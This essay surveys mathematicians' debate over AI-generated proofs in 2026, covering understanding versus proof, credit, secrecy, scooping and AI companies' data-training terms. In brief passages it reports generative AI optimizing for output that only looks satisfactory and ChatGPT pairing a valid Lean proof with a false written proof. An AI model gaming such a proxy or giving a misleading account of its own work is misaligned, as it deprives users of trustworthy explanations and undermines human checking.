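Good problems may run short if people understand too few of the solutions that AI produces. Many mathematicians would regret the lack of understanding even if good problems stayed plentiful, because they see understanding as the purpose of mathematics and problem-solving as a way to reach it. The difference between solving a problem and understanding it mattered little when hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding a good deal about it, but people can now get a proof from an AI system without that understanding.

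### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five Fields Medalists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. It grew out of about a week of discussions. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely, but the signatories considered the matter urgent and invited others to sign.

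The medallists object to AI companies using open problems as benchmarks. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A company that wants to demonstrate its model can stop at the solution, and the medallists call the two sides' goals "severely misaligned".

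They also complain that solutions are often rushed out, with no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. The declaration names no company and gives no examples, but the complaints about haste and missing citations have some basis. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, and the paper's history section left out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

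Another concern is the training of students. Supervisors often suggest a problem mainly to develop a student's skills. If an AI system solves the problem first, the student can still do the work but may have nothing new to publish, and young mathematicians need publications to get jobs.

The medallists accept that AI could deepen and speed up real mathematical study. Their boldest claim is a prediction that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground".

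### Proof scarcity and proof abundance

In his congress essay, Tao says the proxy worked for so long because people had to invent techniques to solve hard problems. Those techniques then attracted students and filled textbooks, so progress towards one goal of mathematics usually brought progress towards the others.

Tao expects this to fail because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. For example, if a government judges hospitals by their waiting times, a hospital can improve its score by turning patients away. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to cause this problem, partly because of the industry's financial incentives and partly because generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, whether or not it has the property people wanted. The second reason hardly applies to a proof that Lean has checked, but it applies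 more to written explanations, which no program can check in the same way.

The essay divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. The later stages could more or less keep up with the first while proofs were scarce, but a backlog forms at each of them once proofs are abundant.

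*When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) reports that automated submissions have led several journals to stop evaluating new manuscripts. Some mathematicians also publish before they have finished checking. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), an AI-assisted paper on how quickly a sequence of random rotations becomes well mixed, came out in August as a "preliminary proof report". Its author had checked the theorem's statement and the proof's overall structure, but nobody had yet rederived every lengthy step by hand.

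Tao adds that a proof can be written too smoothly. When people write proofs, they tend to leave traces of the steps they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out. AI can remove the difficulties that readers learn from along with the typing errors.

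### Who pays for an unexplained proof?

Programmers speak of technical debt when hasty code leaves extra work for whoever has to change it later. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, applies the idea to proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). He starts by observing that nobody can absorb a deep idea passively. Readers have to question it and rebuild it for themselves, so a field needs a great deal of work to master even a well-explained discovery.

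Cohn sees a list of open problems as an invitation. People who accept it benefit from others' guidance, and in return they help others understand the solution and pose new problems where possible. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, a problem Cohn had worked on for many years. He was still glad, because the solution opened up work for others. Within a week, he, Viazovska and three colleagues had used her method to solve the same problem in 24 dimensions.

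AI systems often leave out the second half of this exchange. Cohn describes many of their solutions as "math slop", which may be correct and may contain important new ideas, but is messy, poorly motivated and needlessly complicated. Someone else has to clean them up, and mathematicians give little credit for that. People can cause the same problem without AI. Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture has had little impact because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it, and Cohn's point holds even if the proof is valid.

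Buckmaster's Euler paper shows how much explaining can remain after a proof arrives. He called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Buckmaster is a specialist and had helped direct the search, and the pair worked around the clock to make the proof readable. He still described the paper they published 23 days after getting the result as "AI slop".

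The porous medium paper they released with it shows that the cleaning up can take mathematical invention as well as editing. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, recounts that Claude first produced an overly complicated proof. The three simplified it with their own ideas, some inspired by convex integration, and also used the models to shorten the text.

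Cohn hopes that going through such a proof is at least easier than solving the problem from scratch. If it is, mathematicians who want to understand a problem are better off with a bad proof than with none. They also don't have to work through proofs of results that nobody needs. The remaining complaint is largely that it is unfair for the company to get the publicity while other people do the tedious work.

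Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University makes a similar complaint in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He calls the work of reading, repairing and teaching AI proofs an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. He wrote in August, after OpenAI announced ten results that cost about $2,000 in tokens. That price did not include the years mathematicians might need to turn the proofs into something they can build on.

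Collas calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the residue of mathematical work, and its product understanding, which each person has to rebuild. He describes research as a loop in which people use their understanding to decide where to look, and looking gives them new understanding. Machines now do well at the part that yields theorems. If people don't take up the results, the loop is incomplete, and theorems accumulate without adding to understanding.

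"Residue" is too weak a word for a theorem that somebody needs only as a fact, such as a guarantee that a calculation will finish. But Collas's view has some support in work by the economists Ammon Salter and Ben Martin, who identified six ways that publicly funded research produces benefits. One is published knowledge, and most of the others, such as training people and forming professional networks, depend on the people who do the research.

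Tao's best precedent is from the 1970s, when William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, that other mathematicians left the subject within a couple of years. Thurston thought it still had interesting questions, and blamed their leaving on the difficulty of his papers and the lack of credit left for anyone else. In later work he concentrated on explaining his ways of thinking and was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove. AI companies could likewise drive mathematicians out of many subjects at once.

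### What does an explanation add?

Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, proposes that a good paper shows readers the weak and strong links in its reasoning. A weak link is a step that keeps the result from being stronger, so others know where to direct their efforts. A strong link is a step they might reuse elsewhere. A Lean file contains every step but doesn't mark which are weak or strong links. Constantin and colleagues' theorem identified a weak link in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by showing that the proof's vortex needs pulses that break its symmetry.

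An explanation can be worth much more than an answer. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations have such a formula. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recalls that Abel's original proof is now almost forgotten, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Abel's answer still had some value, because people could stop looking for the formula.

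De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can understand and use. Mathematicians need both. An intelligible argument with gaps can also hold a field back, because mathematicians can't safely build on it and get little credit for filling the gaps. The certainty that Lean provides is therefore valuable.

But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the written explanation that comes with it is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* describes a user who gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. Asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT produced a valid one that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed the theorem,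 but anyone who learned from the written proof would have learned something false. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean files also use different arguments for one estimate of the pressure, although both may be sound.

After the Riemann announcement, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede went further. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they define a proof as something that people can share and understand. This is what mathematicians want from a proof, but it is a misleading description of what happened in November. Lean has verified the theorem, so mathematicians can rely on it even if they can't yet learn from its proof.

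### The comparison with chess and Go

Buckmaster called his and Alpöge's results "a Deep Blue-Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. One consoling reply is that people still play chess, so mathematicians can carry on too. A gloomier argument, which Boston Review reports has circulated among mathematicians, is that AI will solve mathematics because it solved Go and both are games.

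De Toffoli and Duede think both arguments concede too much by treating mathematics as a game. They grant that the process can matter more than the result, as in Twister, which nobody plays to win, or Go, where a losing player can still achieve something. But a Go player tries to win under fixed rules, whereas mathematicians also invent concepts, choose their questions and connect subjects that had seemed separate. A system does not do those things just by answering every question it is given.

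This is a good reply to the claim that AI has already finished mathematics. It is less reliable as a forecast, because it depends on AI staying weak at inventing concepts. If Sahai is right that AI systems already produce beautiful new ideas, an AI proof may contain plenty worth learning, and the main problem is that mathematicians lack the time to learn it.

Sahai compares mathematicians to fellow students who could follow new ideas, but more slowly than the best, and who gave up research. Now everyone in the field will know what it is like to fall behind. He argues that mathematicians should not give up, because society will need people who can understand what AI discovers. He imagines an AI system that proposes a radically new kind of fusion power plant. Communities of people should know why it works and how it might fail before anyone builds it. A proof about the plant holds only within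 a mathematical model, and somebody has to judge whether the model fits the real machine.

The argument is stronger for power plants than for four-dimensional spheres, since little would go wrong if nobody understood the spheres. Sahai answers that mathematicians could form a reserve of people practiced at understanding difficult ideas, whom society could call on when needed. This would justify paying mathematicians, but not necessarily for as much pure mathematics as they do now.

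Avigad agrees with the medallists that when AI does the work, problems can be solved without mathematicians gaining understanding, but is much more hopeful. Mathematicians themselves decide which problems interest them and which solutions they like best, so they can still pursue understanding by taking on harder problems and broader ideas with AI's help. Avigad surprised people at a meeting of technology start-ups by describing mathematicians' published reactions as generally positive.

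Avigad also gives a reason not to judge a proof too early. Felix Klein recalled that when Riemann's lecture on geometry was published in 1868, young mathematicians found much of it obscure but deep. Later generations found it clear because they had grown up with its ideas. Mathematicians may likewise still learn a lot from an AI proof that baffles its first readers.

In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) uses the analogy of a telescope instead of a game. Mathematicians have done the work of both the telescope and the astronomer, and AI separates the two roles. Astronomers can interpret the images a machine collects for them, and they learn a great deal from them. The comparison holds for mathematicians only if they can interpret AI's proofs.

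### Science or profession?

A less sympathetic reading is that the medallists are defending their profession more than their science. The declaration gives this view some support by describing students and ideas as the most precious resources of "our profession". *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, which describes a meeting of about 40 leading mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, reports that fear for jobs was already common before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some people would welcome the end of mathematics as a profession, because machines could open the subject to everyone. It also questioned whether the public would want to subsidize mathematicians to play.

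The mathematician David Bessis blames his colleagues for part of the problem. Bhattacharya, in the Spectator, quotes him as saying that mathematicians "sold a bogus idea of math to billions of people", which he likens to a faulty product they now have to recall. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis gives one of his own theorems as an example. It was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to express. If much of research is like this, mathematicians misled the public when they presented theorems as their main achievement.

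Collas agrees that governments fund mathematicians as if theorems were the product. But he denies that mathematicians are acting like a guild when they insist on judging AI's results, since any science needs people independent of the producer to check its claims. This answers the guild objection as far as checking is concerned, but it doesn't show how many professional mathematicians society needs.

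The medallists' motives are hard to separate, and they could be protecting their profession and still be right about understanding. If professional mathematicians are the main people who turn proofs into textbooks, a smaller profession means less of that work. The profession in the United States was shrinking anyway. Fortune reports that federal funding for mathematics research fell by roughly 72 percent, through cuts that began before AI threatened mathematicians' work, and that doctoral admissions at top research universities fell by 15 percent in 2026. Mathematicians therefore have a financial reason to stress the value of understanding, so what they have done with AI proofs is better evidence than what they say about them.

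### Have people learned from AI proofs?

If people learn nothing from AI proofs, mathematicians should rarely be able to simplify, teach or reuse them. The table shows what happened to six AI results from 2026.

| AI result | What people did with it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (May) | Outside mathematicians checked the disproof and wrote a companion paper | Around the time of the announcement |
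| Non-sofic groups (August) | Mathematicians asked for the key ideas online, and one wrote a note on a related example | Four days |
| Forced Euler blowup (August) | Buckmaster and Alpöge tried to make the proof readable | Not readable after 23 days |
| Forced Navier–Stokes blowup (September) | Lei and Ren wrote a readable account in two parts | About two months |
| Unit fractions | Mathematicians found a simpler proof of a main theorem | Published in November |
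| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Lean specialists confirmed the proof | No explanation by the end of the month |

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was easy to learn from. The approach was straightforward in hindsight and used existing tools, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the experts who analysed it would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking. They had probably not looked because they believed the conjecture, so they also learned something about their own habits from the disproof.

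One of OpenAI's ten August results was the existence of a non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that finite rearrangements can't approximate. By 5 August someone had asked on the website MathOverflow what the key new ideas were, and Francesco Fournier-Facio had written a note about a non-sofic group with an extra property. Fournier-Facio worked with the result even though he was among the mathematicians who complained about OpenAI's publicity. Collas cites the question and the note as examples of people turning the machine's account into scientific progress.

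The work on unit fractions shows unusually clearly what makes AI proofs hard to use. Unit fractions have 1 on top, and adding them gives other fractions, such as 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. An AI-generated paper proved one theorem about such sums with an elaborate four-section argument. It then proved a second theorem by a much more elementary method, but didn't mention that this method also gave a simpler proof of the first. *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations* (2026) extracts that simpler proof and shortens it further. The human mathematicians acknowledge that many papers by people have similar faults. They also found that AI writing improves significantly after several rounds of specific criticism, so companies could reduce these faults before they publish.

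AI can even help find out which ideas a proof needs. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves a theorem in learning theory. The mathematicians already had a proof when they reduced it to a short list of hints for GPT-5.5 Pro. They then removed the hints one by one and tested whether the model could still recover the main steps. One of the alternative arguments they explored this way led to a shorter proof, which they checked and wrote up themselves.

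Some of the difficulty may come from how AI proves results. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems re-proved the propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The researchers compared which earlier results each proof cited. Two AI proofs resembled each other nearly twice as much as an AI proof resembled the human one, and this gap was more likely for more complex propositions. A different approach isn't necessarily worse, but readers may need longer to get used to it.

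People began to reuse the Navier–Stokes proof before they could explain it. Brumfiel quotes James Maynard of Oxford, one of the medallists, as saying in September that it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. That month, *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) applied the proof's variables to an exact solution from 1998. Lei and Ren finished their readable account in November, and it is much longer than the 166-page original.

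The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far larger. Alpöge released it only in Lean and said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000. At Lei and Ren's pace of 166 pages in two months, two people would need about 60 years to get through it. Alpöge suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary, so the real task may be much smaller, but at the end of November nobody had identified the part that matters. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading Lean user, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

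These cases show that people can learn from AI proofs, but not how often they do, because mathematicians start with the famous results and a proof that nobody reads leaves no record. It is also too early to judge how widely the proofs will be taught, since even the unit distance result is less than seven months old. A fairer test would be to take a random sample of the 372 results from OpenAI's October release and count how many of the proofs people had simplified, taught or reused after two years. Researchers would need to do the same for human papers from the same month, since many of those also have few readers.

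## Will mathematicians stop sharing what they are working on?

Mathematicians often tell colleagues about a promising problem long before they solve it. Tao warned in September that AI was giving them a reason to stop, because even a rumour about someone's work could now set off a huge AI effort to solve the problem first. The incentive is real, and some mathematicians say they have already become more guarded. But the evidence is mostly individual accounts, and nobody seems to have measured how common the change is.

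### Why sharing used to be safe

Two weeks after Tao's warning, Auffinger wrote that mathematicians share problems, ideas and whole outlines of an approach, even with visitors they have just met. A listener can point out an obstacle or see a connection that the speaker missed. Auffinger says many major discoveries started with conversations at coffee breaks or on hikes.

He suspects that this openness lasted partly because proofs took so much effort. Someone who heard the outline of a proof at a seminar might still have needed a year to complete it, and the speaker had a head start. If an AI system can complete the outline in an afternoon, that head start gives the speaker much less protection.

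In the Proofs and Prompts essay *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford disputes that mathematics was ever so open. He writes that its history is full of scooping, or publishing a result before the person who was already working on it. He has always thought twice before discussing his own ideas, since a dishonest listener might take them. If his experience is typical, AI is mostly strengthening mathematicians' existing habit of guarding their ideas.

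### When does sharing pay?

An example with invented numbers shows how AI changes the decision to share. Suppose that telling others about a problem brings a mathematician help worth 2 units, and that she loses 10 units if somebody else solves it first. If sharing raises the chance of that loss by p, she gains 2 − 10p units on average, so she benefits from sharing only if p is below 20 percent.

Now suppose she gives a talk to 50 people. Overtaking her would take months of work, so each listener has only a 0.2 percent chance of doing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 percent, and she should give the talk. If AI makes attempts so much easier that each listener's chance rises to 1 percent, the chance that at least one overtakes her becomes 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, and she should keep quiet, even though any given listener is still unlikely to do it.

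| Situation | Value of help | Cost if overtaken | Chance | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to 50 people, before cheap AI | 2 | 10 | 10% | +1 |
| Same talk, with cheap AI | 2 | 10 | 40% | −2 |
| Talk to 20 people, with cheap AI | 2 | 10 | 18% | +0.2 |
| Talk to 50 people, with cheap AI and credit for posing the problem | 2 | 4 | 40% | +0.4 |
| Talk to 50 people, with cheap AI that also replaces half of their help | 1 | 10 | 40% | −3 |

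Sharing can still be worthwhile with a smaller audience. Mathematicians who reason this way would therefore move from blogs and public talks to small groups they trust, rather than stop sharing altogether. People outside those groups, such as students at less well-connected universities, would lose the most.

If mathematicians get credit for posing a problem, they lose less when someone else solves it first. If that loss falls from 10 to 4, sharing is worthwhile as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 50 percent. AGMAI recommends that AI labs cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if a model found the idea independently. This would protect published ideas, but not ideas shared only in conversation.

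The harm also depends on career stage. A doctoral student who loses her thesis problem may lose several years' work, while a professor with a permanent job mostly loses a paper. Young mathematicians therefore have the strongest reason to hide their work, although they tend to need the most help.

Secrecy protects a mathematician only from competing attempts that sharing would have prompted. OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems before its October release, and a company trying that many may attempt a published conjecture whether or not anyone mentions working on it. Secrecy is most useful for new questions and approaches, which Tao wants mathematicians to share.

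### How cheap has overtaking become?

In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, reports trying this on his own field, algebraic combinatorics. The title recalls a science-fiction novel by Liu Cixin in which civilizations hide from each other because any that reveals itself risks destruction. Anderson gave Claude links to a public list of open problems and asked which three were most suitable for an AI to attempt without human help. He then tried three problems using Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

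The models struggled with one of the problems, but they spent a couple of hours on each of the other two and produced papers claiming to solve them. Anderson contributed no mathematics and mostly told the models to keep going. He had not checked the proofs or formalized them in Lean, so they may be wrong. Still, he said he might well have called the papers worth refereeing if a journal had asked him for a quick opinion.

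Anderson calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". But someone who adds a problem to a list without planning to work on it may be delighted when an AI system solves it. The solution hurts people already working on the problem, particularly students who chose it because it was recommended on the list.

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, describes a similar episode involving work that was not on any public list. One respondent's group had presented unfinished work to a visiting student, who later privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. The group had agreed to work on the problem with little AI involvement. The visitor may have meant to help. The respondent was not surprised that AI could solve the problem, but was unnerved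 that the visitor had given no warning.

### Can an AI tool leak an idea?

A mathematician who keeps her ideas from colleagues may still type them into an AI system. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. After OpenAI told Buckmaster about its Navier–Stokes proof, he asked whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

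A person or an AI agent who looks up a stored draft gets the exact text immediately, and a well-run system records who opened it. Training instead uses the draft, along with an enormous amount of other text, to adjust the numbers that determine the model's output. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that trained models do not have access to the original training data, so the finished model cannot open the draft.

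A model can still learn something from the draft. It might become slightly more likely to try a certain kind of wave in a fluid problem, without anybody at the company knowing why. One draft would probably make little difference among so much text, although models are more likely to memorize passages that occur many times. Juhász compares this influence to a person forgetting a conversation and later "independently" rediscovering an idea from it, but he doesn't claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes.

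OpenAI has made several denials, which cover different things:

- Sébastien Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American. This is a denial about the instructions given to the agents and doesn't address training.
- In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that "no specific user data was accessed" to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.
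- The next evening, OpenAI gave the New York Times a stronger denial, which Smithsonian Magazine quotes. It called it "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months had affected the system, whether through training or otherwise.

The last two statements can both be true, although they sound contradictory. The stronger one covers only Buckmaster's prompts from about the second week of July onward. That period includes the pair's breakthrough on 15 August but not the earlier part of their year of work. OpenAI did not explain in the quoted statement how it knew that influence was impossible. It could have known if, for example, the training data had stopped before July or Buckmaster had turned training off.

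De-identifying data means removing names and other details that reveal whose it is. This protects a person's privacy but not their chance to publish an idea first, because a competitor can use a lemma just as well without its author's name. The caveat in OpenAI's announcement therefore matters more to mathematicians than the word "de-identified" might suggest.

There is no public evidence that the drafts contributed to OpenAI's proof. Scientific American reported at the time that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and Lei and Ren's later comparison of the methods gives that claim some support. The dispute nevertheless made people suspicious. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Joseph Perla, who runs a company that makes OpenAI-compatible software, as saying that all the labs read users' chats and copy their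 ideas every day. He offers no evidence in the quoted remark. But Axios reasonably asks what happens when a company that sells research tools can also compete with its customers using vastly more computing power.

### What the data terms say

The default terms depend on the account type. This table lists the main rules from the companies' help pages, most as of August 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
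|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | May train on ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it |
| Institutional accounts | Does not train on Business, Enterprise, Edu or API content by default | Consumer training terms do not cover commercial services such as Claude for Work |
| After the user opts out | Does not train on new conversations | Does not use new or stored chats in future training runs, but cannot remove them from models already trained or in training |
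| If the user rates a reply | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | May store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it |
| Private mode | Does not train on Temporary Chats | Does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude |

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Codex has separate controls for training on full environments, and changing the settings in ChatGPT or the privacy portal doesn't affect them. A mathematician who wants to keep a whole project out of training therefore has to check the Codex controls as well.

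Anthropic's wording, that users "choose to allow" training, can also mislead. Until 2025 the company trained on users' chats only if they had opted in. It then changed its policy to allow training unless they opted out, as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose a setting by 28 September 2025 to keep using Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Even if a user opts out, Anthropic may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safety models, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

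Many young mathematicians probably use AI on individual terms. Of the 181 people who told Brandenberger and colleagues how they pay for an AI subscription, 62 percent paid at least partly themselves and only 23 percent had access through a university or department. Buckmaster paid from his research funds, but his statement doesn't say what kind of account he had or whether he had opted out, so we can't tell from his case whether the ordinary settings protect unpublished work.

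OpenAI offers some academics better default terms. Its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes free accounts for eligible researchers, including mathematicians. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from these accounts, but it may still analyse the data to study how people use ChatGPT.

Mathematicians can greatly reduce the risk from AI tools by choosing the right account and settings, although they have to trust the company to follow its own terms. But these settings can't stop a company from acting on a rumour. OpenAI says it began its September effort because of a rumour, without seeing anybody's drafts.

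### Secrecy in the sixteenth century

Mathematicians have had much stronger incentives to hide their methods in the past. Around 1515, Scipione del Ferro of Bologna worked out how to solve an important type of cubic equation, such as x³ + 6x = 20, and told only a few people. A secret method was valuable because scholars could win students and positions through public contests in which they set problems for each other.

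In 1535 del Ferro's student Antonio Fiore used the method to challenge Niccolò Tartaglia, who worked it out for himself just in time and won. Four years later Tartaglia told Gerolamo Cardano, who promised to keep it secret. Cardano's student Lodovico Ferrari then used it to solve fourth-degree equations, but couldn't publish his result without revealing Tartaglia's. After learning that del Ferro had found the method first, Cardano published everything in 1545. He credited del Ferro and Tartaglia, but Tartaglia was furious.

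The secrecy had made Tartaglia repeat del Ferro's work and had delayed Ferrari's result. Few people could study the method until it was in print. It sometimes required square roots of negative numbers even when the answer was an ordinary number, and Rafael Bombelli's explanation of this in 1572 helped establish complex numbers.

The contests rewarded people for having a solution that others lacked, whereas academic publishing later rewarded them for making one public. But publishing has never much rewarded people who share only a promising question, which mattered less when answering the question took years.

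### What biologists did about it

Auffinger compares mathematics with biology, where new tools for editing genes or imaging molecules can transform a branch of the field within years. These tools generate valuable data, and research groups often keep a discovery to themselves until the product is complete.

AI might make mathematicians behave more like biologists, who can be tempted to hide their data because it can take years to collect but only minutes to copy. Mathematical ideas have always been easy to copy too, but turning them into proofs was hard. Once AI can do that easily, mathematicians may be just as tempted to hide their ideas.

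Biologists have also changed these incentives deliberately. Under the Bermuda Principles, which date from the Human Genome Project, scientists were expected to make DNA sequences public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to balance openness with recognition for the people who produced the data, and it gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies as well. Auffinger doesn't know what the mathematical equivalent would be.

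A similar rule would be harder to enforce in mathematics than in DNA sequencing. Funding agencies paid for much of the sequencing and could require grant recipients to release their data. They can't set such conditions for an AI company that spends its own money on a mathematical problem. It is also much harder to prove that a research direction began with a remark at a seminar than to tell where a DNA sequence came from.

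### Can competition and secrecy speed up discovery?

The genome project also suggests that competition can speed up research. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome faster than the public project. Within months the public project had moved its target date for a complete sequence from 2005 to 2003. But Celera could use the data that the public project released every day, while restricting access to its own. Mathematicians who publish their ideas are at a similar disadvantage when competing with AI companies that keep their search records private.

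Juhász argues that the public benefits from discoveries however people make them. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who refuse to use AI to find a cure within weeks because they value the slow process of running experiments. He considers poor attribution and the misuse of confidential ideas unacceptable, but he wants mathematicians to judge competition separately. On this view, OpenAI did nothing wrong merely by working on a problem after hearing a rumour about it.

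The September race produced a Navier–Stokes proof within days, but also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to release their Euler paper before they had made it readable. The cancer example is strongest for problems whose answers people urgently need, and Tao had argued that Navier–Stokes was not one of them.

Secrecy can also help a mathematician concentrate. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem largely in secret for about seven years, and later said that talking about it casually attracted too much interest for him to focus. He announced a proof in 1993, but it contained a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired the next year. Working more openly might have exposed the gap sooner, but it might also have kept Wiles from getting that far.

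Tao's argument partly supports temporary secrecy. He complained that AI can solve a problem before the original research project "has time to reach its full potential". If so, a small group that hides a new problem for a year may learn more from it than the whole field would after an AI company had solved it. But if every group does this, the field suffers, because each group misses the others' suggestions and warnings.

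### Has behaviour changed since September?

Auffinger wrote on 22 September that colleagues had told him they would no longer post papers on arXiv, the public website where most mathematicians release their work before journal publication. He had begun advising his own students to be extra careful when sharing unfinished work. He had also seen young researchers post rushed papers because they feared that others could quickly carry out strategies outlined in earlier work.

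Those reports describe opposite responses to the fear of competition, but the same mathematician may respond in both ways. She may hide a question while she works on it, then publish the answer as soon as she has one. The number of new papers could therefore rise even as people share less about their ideas, so a count of papers can't show whether Tao's prediction is coming true.

Brandenberger and colleagues collected their responses between 17 September and 8 October. One respondent had become afraid to share ongoing work, "which I love doing". Another was reluctant to share even finished papers on social media, and had never given an AI system any original research ideas. A third thought it was no longer possible to mention open problems or ideas for future work in a paper. If many mathematicians stop mentioning them, others will lose a source of problems.

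The fear also affects which problems people choose. One respondent had been put off at least two projects because working on publicly known conjectures felt risky. Another was unsure what to work on except problems that nobody had yet written down. A third argued for more openness, with mathematicians asking around more often before starting on a problem so that they don't compete by accident.

The survey can't show how common any of this is. None of its multiple-choice questions covered whether people had begun to share less, and the organizers describe it as an informal temperature check. They sent it through colleagues and mailing lists, then published a random half of the written answers. Almost all the responses came before OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, and that release may have made people more cautious.

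The worry predates the Navier–Stokes dispute. Silicon Reckoner's *This year's NASEM meeting* discusses a New York Times article of 8 June about mathematicians who had spent years on a problem and were then "Scooped by A.I." Without figures from before the summer, nobody can say how much of the caution people now report is new.

There is little other evidence. No public data seem to show that mathematicians are delaying their papers, and no seminar or conference appears to have announced rules against giving speakers' unfinished ideas to an AI system. Such changes might take more than three months to show up, and a drop in private conversations would leave no record.

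Some mathematicians have become more open. Colbrook's list of open problems and Kim Morrison's project to formalize a proof about exotic spheres are both public and invite contributions. Anderson publicly posted his prompts and the unverified papers. But the sphere proof and Anderson's papers already claimed a solution, so the people sharing them had less to lose than a student with a promising idea and no proof.

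## What do mathematicians propose, and what have the companies done?

Mathematicians can't stop a company from working on a problem, so they mostly propose changing what they reward each other for. They also propose that the companies release their results differently. OpenAI has consulted mathematicians and followed some of their advice, but it has shown no sign of stopping work on famous problems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not seem to have replied publicly.

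### Problems that need more than an answer

Tao has proposed that mathematicians label some open problems "analysis-required". Most of the credit for such a problem would go to whoever explained the answer, and a bare answer would earn little. He had feared that an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes would leave people with no reason to study the problem further. With the label, they could still earn credit by explaining the solution.

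Take the Hadamard matrix of order 668, which Epoch AI recorded in August as solved by AI, and suppose that somebody had posted it with this label. In such a grid of plus and minus signs, any two rows agree in exactly half their places, as in this one of size 4:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

Mathematicians conjecture that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of four. A classic method gives one of size p + 1 whenever p is a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the prime 11 gives a grid of size 12. The method fails at 668 because 667 is not prime (667 = 23 × 29). The person posting the problem could therefore ask for a grid of size 668 and also ask whether it follows a pattern that works for other sizes the method misses, such as 716 (715 = 5 × 11 × 13).

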